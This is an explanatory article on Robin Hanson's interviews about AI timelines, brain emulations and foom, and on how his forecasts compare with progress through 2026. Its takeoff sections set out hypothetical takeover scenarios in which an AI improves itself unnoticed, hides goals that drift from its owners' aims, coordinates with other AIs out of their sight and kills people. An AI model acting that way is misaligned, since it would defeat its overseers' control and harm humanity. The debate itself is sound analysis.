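# Robin Hanson's 2023 interviews on AI timelines, brain emulations and takeoff

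## The interviews and the debate behind them

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia. In 2023 he gave many interviews about artificial intelligence. He discussed when machines might match people, what an economy of copied human minds would look like, and why he doubted that a single AI would suddenly take over the world. He also spoke about alien civilisations that spread through space, a subject that had taken up much of his time the year before.

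Hanson set out his views on AI on various programmes between 2019 and 2024, with a cluster in the spring of 2023. None of the 2023 interviews on record was with Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster whose long conversations with AI researchers drew a wide audience that year. Patel interviewed Hanson in August 2020, mostly on other subjects.

Hanson came to economics late. He holds master's degrees in physics and philosophy from Chicago and a doctorate in social science from Caltech, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to the biography in *Existential Hope with Robin Hanson*. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts work and daily life in a world where engineers can copy human brains into computers. *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), written with Kevin Simler, is about the motives people hide from themselves. He also did early work on prediction markets,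 where people bet on future events and the odds serve as a forecast.

### Five terms

*Human-level AI* means AI that can do nearly every mental task a person can do. This is what Hanson means when he puts a date on AI, so a machine that excels at only one task does not settle whether he was right. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but cannot book a hotel is far below human level, while a system that could also replace a travel agent, an arbiter and a journalist would be at or near it.

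An *em*, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, close enough to behave as that person would. It is similar to the emulators that run old video games on a laptop. An emulator imitates the old console's chips so closely that the game runs as it always did, and its programmer doesn't have to understand the game. In the same way, someone could build an em without understanding how the brain it copies thinks. An em would have one person's memories and habits, whereas a chatbot learns from the text of millions of writers and isn't a copy of any one of them.

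*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is like the time between a girl's first chess win against her father and his last win against her, which might be a month or ten years. Disputes about takeoff are partly about how long it would last and partly about whether it would happen in one place or in many places at about the same time.

*Foom* is a takeoff in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can respond. It would be as if a corner bakery found a way to run itself slightly better, used that skill to find larger improvements, and within a week earned more than all other businesses combined. A foom could in principle end well, but people who fear one usually expect *AI doom*, in which AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

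Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from how similar cases turned out, instead of from the details of the case at hand. Suppose a builder promises a family a new kitchen in six weeks. The family could go through his schedule line by line, or they could take the outside view and ask the neighbours how long their kitchens took. The hard part is deciding which neighbours' kitchens were similar enough. Much of the disagreement over AI takeoff comes from the same difficulty, because people who agree that history is a guide still pick different periods to forecast from.

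### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson was arguing about foom long before chatbots made it topical. In 2008 he shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Late that year the two debated the subject in posts over several weeks. Yudkowsky held that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly go from modest to vastly superhuman ability within a single project, because each improvement would help it find the next. Hanson expected AI to grow more like earlier technologies, through contributions from many firms that trade with one another, with no one project far ahead of the rest. They debated again in person in 2011, at an event hosted by the trading firm Jane Street, and neither changed the other's mind. In September 2026 Jane Street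 used a sponsor's message on the Dwarkesh Podcast to recall the 2011 debate and advertise a new panel on the same subject in San Francisco that October, with four younger researchers in place of Hanson and Yudkowsky.

### Why 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks people with no interest in AI research were using a capable language model. In February 2023 Yudkowsky went on *Bankless*, a podcast that mostly covers cryptocurrency, and told its hosts that he expected AI to kill everyone and saw no workable plan to prevent it. The episode reached far beyond the podcast's usual audience.

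One listener was Richard Hanania, a political commentator who hosted the podcast of the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology. Hanania wrote in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that the appearance had taken him aback. He found Yudkowsky's "arrogant doomerism" charming and thought it helped explain why the ideas had spread. He invited Hanson on as the best-known person to have argued the other side at length. Hanson had written posts on foom from 2009 through 2022. *Bankless* also had Hanson on a month later, under the title "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong".

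Hanson's public list of his appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, shows that people's interest in him shifted from aliens toward AI risk between 2022 and 2023. The list has one entry under AI risk for 2022 and 22 for 2023, though the 2023 entries stop in August. Entries under aliens fell from 23 in 2022 to five in 2023. Some of the AI entries are news articles that quote him or discuss his views, so fewer than 22 are conversations with him.

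In the first half of May 2023 alone, Hanson discussed AI risk with Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts; with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the investor William Eden, both on 9 May; and with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers AI doom close to certain. In the same two weeks, he also spoke with Ronny Fernandez on Divia Eden's podcast, had a discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and appeared at an event at the magazine *Reason* with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, to discuss whether AI development should pause.

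That last question was new. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating a hypothetical machine for a small readership. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. By that spring, interviewers were asking Hanson what governments and companies should do that year.

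### The Patel interview of 2020

Patel's conversation with Hanson, "The Long View", runs for an hour and forty minutes. The video version, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Robin Hanson* (2020), went up on 31 August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Patel began with Hanson's essays on why hardly anyone with substantial resources plans for the distant future. He asked whether this was simply because the future is too unpredictable for such planning to work. They then discussed discount rates, which measure how much less people value later benefits, and whether a nation, firm or religion could build up resources for its long-term goals without its members diverting them.

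That took the first fifteen minutes. The chapter headings on the episode's page, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Robin Hanson*, show how widely the rest ranged:

- conscious and subconscious intelligence, and meditators
- signalling, norms and hidden motives, then conversation
- the nominees in the 2020 American election
- nerds in start-ups and in social science, and Hanson's own place in academia
- dominance as an explanation of paternalism
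- remote work
- advice for a twenty-year-old
- "idea futures", Hanson's early name for prediction markets
- the reform of institutions

None of the headings mentions AI or ems, and nothing in them or in Patel's opening question is about when human-level AI will arrive or how a takeoff would go. The subjects, which include twelve minutes on remote work, are closer to those of *The Elephant in the Brain* than *The Age of Em*.

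The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sitemap* pages for 2023, 2024 and 2025 list no later episodes with Hanson. The 2026 listings show none between 6 March and 22 May, or from late June through 13 November. The evidence for 2021 and 2022 is more indirect. Hanson's own list has no entry for Patel under AI risk in either year. A later conversation on another subject remains possible, but a 2023 interview on AI timelines and takeoff is inconsistent with these records.

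Someone could easily misremember Hanson as one of Patel's guests in 2023, because several guests that year discussed Hanson's subjects. Yudkowsky appeared in an episode with the words "Why AI will kill us" in its title. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, spent the first of his two episodes on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their designers intend, talked about preventing an AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had become one of the main funders of work on AI risk, discussed whether this is the most important century in history. Hanson gave his own interviews on these subjects elsewhere.

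### The interviews that carry his views

Six interviews on five programmes cover these topics. The earliest is AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, which Asya Bergal and Robert Long conducted on 5 September 2019. They asked him about AI risk and timelines, and he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and the money had other uses in the meantime. The interview predates OpenAI's release of GPT-3, the language model that first persuaded many researchers that such systems could do a wide range of tasks, and it serves as a baseline for the later interviews.

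Gus Docker interviewed Hanson twice for the Future of Life Institute's podcast in November 2022. One episode was about what Hanson calls grabby civilisations, which are alien civilisations that expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy, and keep others from arising there. The other was about forecasting AI.

Hanania's interview, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), followed in March. It runs an hour and forty-two minutes and is mainly about foom. David Hoffman and Ryan Adams interviewed Hanson on *Bankless* in April, and Nathan Labenz interviewed him for *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast about AI, in February 2024.

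| Date | Programme | Interviewer | Main subjects | Within 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2019 | AI Impacts | Asya Bergal, Robert Long | AI risk and timelines | No (baseline) |
| 17 November 2022 | Future of Life Institute Podcast | Gus Docker | Grabby civilisations and when humanity might meet them | No |
| 24 November 2022 | Future of Life Institute Podcast | Gus Docker | Forecasting AI | No |
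| 13 March 2023 | CSPI Podcast, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* | Richard Hanania | Foom, the nature of intelligence, consciousness | Yes |
| 17 April 2023 | *Bankless* | David Hoffman, Ryan Adams | Reply to Yudkowsky on foom and AI doom | Yes |
| February 2024 | *The Cognitive Revolution* | Nathan Labenz | AI progress and ems | No |

Only two of the six interviews are from 2023. The others matter because Hanson formed his opinions on these subjects long before that year, and because readers can tell from the dates what he could have been reacting to. Docker's episode on AI came out six days before ChatGPT, so Hanson's comments in it about timing were not a response to ChatGPT's success. Hanania's came out on 13 March 2023 (Hanson's list has the 14th), and OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March. *Bankless* is therefore the first interview in the table in which Hanson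 could have taken the public release of GPT-4 into account. By the time he spoke to Labenz, the model had been in use for almost a year.

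## When he expected human-level AI, and what has happened since

Hanson expected human-level AI much later than most AI researchers did. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, contrasted this with the researchers' estimate of about fifty years. She thought the gap explained much of his disagreement with people who want more work on AI risk now.

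An online magazine later asked six people when there would be even odds of a machine matching or exceeding most humans in every intellectual domain. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson answered roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty. He was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years" and said he would be happy to bet on it. The piece is undated, but he names GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the systems then in the news, which suggests it is from around 2022.

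### Extrapolating from twenty years of progress

Hanson starts with someone who has worked in one area of AI for twenty years, and asks how far that area has moved toward human ability in that time. He then assumes progress will continue at the same pace. If the area has moved 10% of the way, reaching human ability would take 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years in total. If it has moved 5%, the total would be 400 years. Subtracting the twenty years already spent leaves 180 to 380 years. Hanson published a calculation of this kind in 2012, and he defended its logic when AI Impacts raised it in 2019.

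Hanson objected to simply asking researchers when human-level AI will arrive, because their answers are inconsistent. They tend to say that computers will be able to do almost everything in forty or fifty years, but that most people will lose their jobs roughly twice as far in the future, even though machines that did everything more cheaply would take those jobs. He attributed this to a difference in how people think about near and distant things, which psychologists study in construal-level theory. For example, someone may feel sure of having a happy marriage one day but unsure how next week will go with their current partner. Similarly, researchers forget the obstacles when they think about AI in general, but remember them when they think about their own unsolved problems.

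That is a fair reason to prefer the narrow question, but answering it still requires a guess about the total distance to human-level AI, which nobody has reached. The result also depends heavily on assuming a constant pace. Suppose a field covers 10% of the distance in its first twenty years, and each later twenty-year stretch covers twice as much as the one before. It is 30% of the way after forty years and 70% after sixty, and it arrives after about 67 years, instead of the 200 it would take at a constant pace. Hanson acknowledged that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay broadly similar.

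If human-level AI depended on one discovery that could come in any year, and the average wait was two centuries, the chance of it arriving next year would be 0.5%. Hanson agreed that this would be high enough to justify doing something. He thought the real chance was much lower because AI progress has little *lumpiness*, meaning that it comes mostly in small steps and only occasionally in large jumps. Progress made in many small steps takes roughly as long as expected, perhaps 10% more or less. One of his examples was the performance of the best locomotives, which has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800.

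### Booms and demonstrations

Hanson had a personal reason to distrust impressive demonstrations. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about new AI systems, concluded that machines must be close to outthinking people, and left his course to do AI research in Silicon Valley. He later wrote that he had been "quite wrong."

In 2019 Hanson listed booms of interest in AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, the 1990s, and the late 2010s. Each time, people pointed to machines doing things no machine had done before. In the 1960s some researchers thought a program that could master chess could do anything. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, was a large step, but he thought it was in line with the previous seventy years of computing.

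He took the same view after ChatGPT. In March 2023 he told Hanania that bursts of excitement about automation come roughly every thirty years, that ChatGPT was not close to human ability, and that most firms lacked the data to use machine learning. He had made the first point before. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (Hanson 2015), he reviewed Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* under a line about seeing dark omens in new tech demos. In an earlier blog post, quoted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way*, he wrote that machines had displaced workers at a "pretty slow & steady rate" through every boom.

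The record is a good reason not to infer from one impressive program that human-level AI is near. It is weaker evidence about any particular boom, because there have been only about four, and someone who bets against every boom will be right until one leads to human-level AI. The remark about data soon became outdated. It applies to machine learning in which a firm trains a model on its own records, but a language model comes already trained, so a firm with no useful data can start using it the same day.

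### Measuring jobs and pay

Hanson prefers to look at how income is divided. In his answer about 2150, he wrote that far more income goes to human workers than to machines, far more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. He said AI's share had long been tiny and was rising very slowly, and that the time to worry about AI displacing people would be when that share became high.

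He also told AI Impacts that he would like to see someone track the automation of American jobs as a stand-in for AI progress. A few months later, he and Keller Scholl released a study that did so. It responded to predictions like the one a moderator put to twelve Democratic presidential candidates in October 2019, that a quarter of American jobs could disappear within ten years. Overcoming Bias' *Automation* argues that revolutions usually grow out of earlier trends, so a revolution that close should already have left traces. Scholl and Hanson looked for those traces in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019.

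Scholl and Hanson reasoned that a new kind of technology should change how much automation there is, how fast it spreads and which jobs it reaches. Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* reports "no change whatsoever" in the kinds of jobs more likely to be automated. Scholl and Hanson also found no net change in the overall level of automation, though Hanson allowed that language habits might obscure a change. For instance, people may call a job "highly automated" only by the standards of their own time.

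This is decent evidence against the alarm of the 2010s. By then *deep learning*, the technique behind most modern AI, had attracted excited forecasts for years, but the pattern of automation looked the same as before. The data end in 2019, before GPT-3, so they aren't evidence about language models. The show notes for Hanson's 2024 interview with Labenz still linked to the essay.

### The innovation pause

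Around the end of 2023 Hanson added a deadline, because he expects falling birth rates to cause an *innovation pause*, a long halt in technical progress as the world's population shrinks. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on Overcoming Bias, argues that the world finds new ideas at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy, and that the economy will shrink as population falls from a peak in perhaps thirty years. He expects innovation to dwindle until fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later.

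How much innovation is left before then? Hanson supposes that the economy keeps growing for thirty years, doubling every *D* years, and then shrinks forever, halving every *H* years. Because innovation follows output, all the output of the shrinking economy can be added up and compared with what a growing one would have produced. Starting from size 1, the shrinking economy produces *H* ÷ ln 2 over all future time. A growing one produces *D*(2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) ÷ ln 2 in its first *T* years. Setting the two equal gives:

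*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

If *D* is 23.9 years, close to the average since 1980, and *H* is 60, *T* is about 43 years. Adding the thirty years of growth gives 73. This figure measures the innovation the world would get in 73 years of normal growth, not calendar time.

| Children per woman | Years for population to halve | Years' worth of innovation left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 73 |
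| 1.68 | 120 | 92 |

The last row is a little generous. If 2.1 children per woman keep a population steady, as demographers usually assume, a rate of 1.68 halves it in about 93 years, which leaves about 85 years' worth of innovation.

Cheap human-level AI would prevent the pause, since machines could replace the missing workers and researchers. Hanson thought developing it in time would be "quite a challenge", and that policies to slow AI would make it even harder. This gives him an unusual reason to oppose such policies, because he thinks a delay of a few decades could turn into one of centuries.

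In *Is AGI Far?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview of Hanson with Labenz, released on 27 February 2024, the chapter title "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years" most likely refers to the time available before innovation pauses, rather than to a forecast much earlier than 2150. In The Cognitive Revolution's chapter list, that chapter starts two minutes after one on "a several century innovation pause", and the blog post gives the same range, sixty to ninety years, for the innovation still to come. A later chapter is about reaching and exceeding human-level AI "in the next 1000 years".

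The pause fits badly with his median of 2150, which was well over a century away when he gave it. If AI needs that many more years of innovation at the familiar rate, it won't arrive before the pause. It would arrive only after growth resumed, which could be centuries later.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption of a fixed link between people and ideas. One reader commented on the post that innovation had made population growth possible, and that better institutions could produce more innovation from a much smaller population. Hanson had already argued in the post that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success. AI that does research would also make innovation less dependent on population, possibly well before it reached human level at everything else.

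### Two critics with long timelines of their own

The most direct criticism of Hanson's extrapolation came from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also expected a long wait. Patel interviewed them in April 2025 for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They had worked on forecasting at the research group Epoch AI and then founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. One expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker can by around 2045, and the other somewhat sooner.

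They pointed out that AI has automated only a very small fraction of the economy, and that extending that trend, as they said Hanson likes to do, puts full automation centuries away. They preferred to count the major abilities AI had gained. Over roughly ten years it had learned to play complex games, then to use language, and then to reason, write code and do mathematics, which is about one major ability every three years. They suggested that the missing abilities might include staying coherent over long tasks, acting independently, and handling sights and sounds as a person does. At the same rate, gaining three more would take nine years.

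Their own dates were later because of the cost. Each ability had come with roughly a thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. They thought that computing power could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before the chips and power stations took up a sizeable share of world output.

Hanson does not appear to have replied publicly, but his 2019 description of intelligence suggests what he might say. He thought minds are clever mainly because they have a great many specialised tools. If so, a list of three missing abilities leaves out most of what AI still needs. Erdil and Besiroglu partly agreed with this view. They said people underestimate how varied jobs are, and that booking flights, for example, is only a small part of what a travel agent does.

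The dispute is partly about whether to measure progress by the automated share of the economy or by what AI can do, and neither measure is obviously right. The automated share is measurable, but it can stay near zero while AI gains the abilities needed to raise it. Counting abilities captures that progress, but the forecaster has to decide which ones to count.

Erdil had once been closer to Hanson's view. On a podcast from Epoch AI, he said that before he knew much about AI, he might have guessed 200 years until the economy grew by 30% a year, based on the outside view alone. By 2025 he expected AI capable of any remote job in about thirty years, down from forty in late 2023. He was moved most by revenue, which he considered more objective evidence than progress in mathematics.

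### The evidence by December 2026

AI has progressed much faster on tests of ability than Hanson's method would suggest. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were solved in six months, during a run of AI results. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar environments that people can solve, the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools.

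If asked Hanson's question today, a mathematician would be unlikely to say that AI had come 5% or 10% of the way in twenty years, though someone who studies how well AI runs a company might. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the jump in AI revenue, a mathematical breakthrough and AI's continuing struggles to run a business among the year's main evidence. Human-level AI would have to do nearly all remote freelance work, but MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) noted in April that AI was still failing at more than 95% of such projects.

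Revenue is closer to the kind of evidence he asks for. In late 2023 Erdil thought the leading laboratories might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year within a decade. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue alone was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November 2026, though that was roughly the same as two months before.

This is still very little compared with what people earn. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel estimated knowledge workers' wages at tens of trillions of dollars a year and argued that firms would spend trillions on AI if it could really do that work. If those wages come to $25 trillion, OpenAI's revenue equals 0.2% of them. That is an average gain of 0.05 percentage points a year over the four years since ChatGPT's release, and at that rate revenue would take 2,000 years to match the whole wage bill. But OpenAI's revenue in the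 third quarter of 2026 was almost three times what it had been a year earlier. If it tripled every year, it would match the wage bill in under six years. I wouldn't trust either figure as a forecast, but they show how little we can conclude from Hanson's preferred measure until we know whether its growth is closer to linear or exponential.

Economic growth may be an even later signal. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, notes that American income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones, a Stanford economist who took leave in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI eliminates eight hours of work from a ten-hour project, the project still takes two hours, however clever the AI becomes. Growth would speed up sharply,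 perhaps to more than 5% a year, only once AI had automated nearly all the weak links.

If Jones is right, we should expect slow growth now whether human-level AI is ten years away or a century away. That weakens Hanson's case for long timelines, though it supports his view that impressive machines do not quickly transform an economy. Narayanan (2026) similarly argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he thinks self-improving AI should be taken seriously.

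Forecasters' estimates have meanwhile moved a long way from Hanson's. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That prediction may be wrong, but recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

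### His recent statements and a bet

Hanson has not followed the forecasters. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview from about 2026, he said he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the future he described in *The Age of Em* would come later than he had hoped. Asked how technology would develop over the next ten to twenty years, he gave no date for human-level AI. He said he was interested in the long run, not the latest press releases, and cared more about reliable change than fast change. He also argued that technology has long been unable to change faster than society can adapt.

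He does have a bet with Matthew Barnett, the Epoch AI researcher who argued for shorter timelines in the podcast with Erdil. The bet is about whether ems will arrive before human-level AI that engineers build from scratch, not about when either arrives, so Hanson could lose it in 2030 or in 2150. Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and the 71 who answered gave Hanson a 3% chance.

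## Why he doubted a sudden AI takeover

Hanson thought a sudden AI takeover was possible but very unlikely. When Hanania asked him in March 2023 how likely it was that Yudkowsky was completely right, he said "less than 1%". Hanania asked whether he meant less than 0.1%, but Hanson moved on to whether this was the right time to work on the problem. His figure covers only foom followed by AI doom. He did expect AI to displace humanity eventually, but by slower and mostly lawful means.

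Ten days earlier, in *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) had described a Twitter feed full of people who thought releasing models like ChatGPT was irresponsible because such a system might have killed everyone. He replied mostly as he had since 2008.

### The story and its assumptions

On Bankless that April, Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario. In it, a firm owns an AI that does some ordinary job, and asks it to improve itself. The AI finds a far better method than any other AI has. The method works on nearly every kind of task, and keeps working until the AI is perhaps ten billion times better than when it started. The owners don't notice. Along the way the AI changes from a tool into an agent, which has its own goals and plans how to reach them. Those goals drift until they have nothing to do with what the owners wanted. By then the AI is stronger than the rest of the world combined, and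 it kills people because it has another use for their atoms.

Hanson thought most of these steps unlikely, and all of them together very unlikely. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and debated Hanson in 2024, illustrated this reasoning with numbers. If the scenario depends on seven assumptions, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

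Shapira objected that the assumptions are not independent. An AI that had become vastly more capable, and wanted something its owners didn't, would probably also be good at hiding it. If the first assumption has a 50% chance and each of the other six is 90% likely once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all seven hold is 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 27%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, but for an estimate below 1%, several of the assumptions must be unlikely even when the others are true.

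Readers of Hanson's April 2023 essay "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" also pointed out that the story doesn't need the AI's goals to change, because its developers might have given it the wrong goals in the first place. This is closer to what Yudkowsky now argues. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI far beyond human ability would very likely pursue the wrong goals if engineers built it with anything like today's methods.

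### What history can show

Hanson's main objection was that foom has no precedent. The world economy consists of many firms and places, and even a successful invention usually makes a modest difference to one industry or region. In a foom, a system too minor for the world to notice would outgrow the rest of the economy before anyone could respond.

A few innovations are large, and the largest Hanson could think of were those that led to humans, farming and industry. He told Hanania that these sped up the growth of the whole world, whereas foom would require an innovation at least as large within one tiny part of it.

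According to Hanson on Bankless, Yudkowsky answers that the only useful comparisons are the rise of the human brain and perhaps of life itself, not the last few centuries. Shapira similarly argued that the "whole world" that sped up was the human world, using tigers as an example. Tigers didn't share in the Industrial Revolution, and by the time its effects were plain, they couldn't evolve fast enough to adapt.

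Hanson had already accepted part of this. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that humans mostly displaced earlier species because those species could not share innovations well. Since then, he argued, sharing has let most of the world gain from even the biggest inventions. So a lot depends on whether people could use what advanced AIs discover, as one country can copy another's steam engines, or would be left behind as other apes were. Economic history since 1800 can't settle that, because it only covers sharing among humans, and no AI result from 2025 or 2026 settles it either. Even among humans, sharing often came too late to help. The Aztecs, for example, gained nothing from European ships and guns before the Spanish used them to conquer Mexico.

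### Firms that improve slowly

Hanania was struck by Hanson's claim that superintelligence already exists. A corporation such as Walmart can do far more than any one person. It has goals and tries to improve itself, but it improves slowly and has not taken over the world. Hanson had made fun of the idea of rapid self-improvement in a 2011 post, "The Betterness Explosion". In it, someone discovers a theory of how to be better, uses it to become better at everything, including the theory, and is soon able to rule the world. But "better" is only a word for many separate improvements, and Hanson suspected that the same was largely true of "intelligence".

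Shapira replied that corporations are only mildly superintelligent, because they still rely on their employees' brains. He had in mind an AI that could make a billion copies of itself, each much better than the best human at everything. This is a good reason not to rely on the comparison with corporations, since a software company can run as many copies of its best model as its chips allow, while Walmart can't quickly copy its best buyer. But foom also requires one company to build such an AI long before the others, and Shapira's reply doesn't show that this would happen.

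### Learning from a slow world

Hanson took his next argument from Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who built early programs that searched for new concepts. Lenat pictured knowledge as a hierarchy, with a few very general ideas at the top and a huge number of specific facts below. Someone who runs a coal plant needs to know a little thermodynamics, but also where the pipes come in and which workers can't work on Thursdays. A single general idea is more useful than a single specific fact, but Hanson agreed with Lenat that most useful knowledge is specific. A machine can't work out this specific knowledge by thinking harder, so it has to learn from people who already know it, or try things in the world and wait for the results.

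Hanson thought stories of a sudden takeover so often include nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, because ordinary manufacturing is too slow. Building a tank factory takes years, so an AI that conquers the world in a week needs something tiny and fast. He accepted the engineer Eric Drexler's case that such machines are physically possible, but doubted that anyone could design the first one by calculation alone, without years of laboratory work.

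The best evidence against Hanson's view comes from games. Bensinger and colleagues note that within a year Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Shapira pointed out that someone in 1970 could have attributed human skill at chess to centuries of books and shared lessons, and that AlphaZero later surpassed human players starting from only the rules. But Hanson had already made an exception for games in the same interview, because a program can generate all the data it needs from the rules.

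By 2026 the exception had become much larger. Computers can check proofs and run code, so AI can practise both without waiting for real-world results, and AI research uses these skills most. The argument still holds for factories and hospitals. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same distinction, and predicts that better models will do less than people assume to remove the obstacles to using them. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, rather than to a separate species.

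### More researchers, and AI that does research

Hanson also told Hanania that doubling the number of researchers would not double economic growth, so doubling how fast they think wouldn't either. Economists generally agree, because researchers duplicate one another's work and find the easy ideas first. But the gain could still be large. If progress rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, doubling them would speed it up by 41%, and having a hundred times as many would make it ten times as fast. AI researchers could also improve the AI that does the research, which would in effect add more researchers.

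Something like this has begun. Technologik notes that AI already helps developers filter data, write code and set up experiments. In February 2026, FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two each leading American laboratory would have an effective workforce of tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. Even if it is right, a workforce a hundred times as large would not make progress a hundred times as fast, for the reason Hanson gave.

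AI that does this work fits poorly with Hanson's view that AI systems rarely try to improve themselves and usually fail when they do. It fits better with his view that progress comes in small steps, since filtering data and writing code are ordinary tasks, not the single huge improvement that foom requires. But a long series of small steps could still happen very fast if AI carries out most of them.

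### Rivals, and owners who watch

Foom also requires the improving AI to get far ahead of every other AI. Hanania suggested that a hedge fund's AI might make enough money to take over. Hanson answered that many hedge funds already use AI, so that fund's AI would have to be far better than the others. Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes him as expecting "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply AIs, each of the best AIs has close competitors, and both customers and courts punish bad behaviour.

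On Bankless he added that the biggest companies might have the best systems because they could afford the most hardware, but that the basic software was public and many smaller projects could use it too. The high test scores of November 2026 came from two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports his view. But public scores can't show how far ahead a laboratory's unreleased models might be.

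Competition between laboratories is less of a safeguard against a takeover if the AIs work together, but Hanson thought they would have trouble doing so. He said on Bankless that political coalitions are unstable, and that a future conflict might as easily set old against young, with AIs on both sides, as humans against robots. One reader, commenting on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defended this view by arguing that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't think of themselves as a team. Another reader replied that if the AIs' goals were wrong, the outcome might look much the same without a formal alliance. AIs that are copies of one model, trained in the same way, also have much more in common than clever people do.

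Hanson assumed that AIs would struggle to cooperate and that their owners would be watching them. Both assumptions would fail if AIs coordinated without their owners noticing. He thought a secret plan would be hard to hide. He asked Hanania where the code for a plot to take over the world would sit in a program that schedules cabs, and how the programmers could not know it was running. This argument is good for ordinary software but less reassuring for a language model, because its abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

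Hanson had also expected most AIs to be narrow tools, and so unlikely to develop plans for the world. He said on Bankless that a route planner that became superhuman would just plan better routes. Firms might build some general agents, but they would know what they had built and watch it more carefully. His forecast of mostly narrow tools has held up poorly, since the most widely used AI systems are general models that companies sell as agents for coding, research and office work. An agent that can do many jobs doesn't necessarily have goals beyond its current task, but Hanson can no longer count agency as an unlikely extra step toward a takeover.

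### Waiting for a concrete problem

Hanson thought foom was unlikely, and he was even more confident that 2023 was too early to work on the problem. He asked Hanania to imagine someone in 1500 trying to advise the twentieth century on tanks and nuclear weapons. That person could talk in abstractions or practise on windmills. Hanson thought people working on AI risk were in the same position, and advised them to save their resources, keep watch, and be ready to act when a dangerous system took concrete form.

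On Bankless, he opposed the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter. He said researchers would learn little in six months, so the real purpose must be to give governments time to make the pause permanent. He compared this to nuclear power, which could never become cheap because regulators kept asking for more safety. He also said America would lose its lead if the pause was not global.

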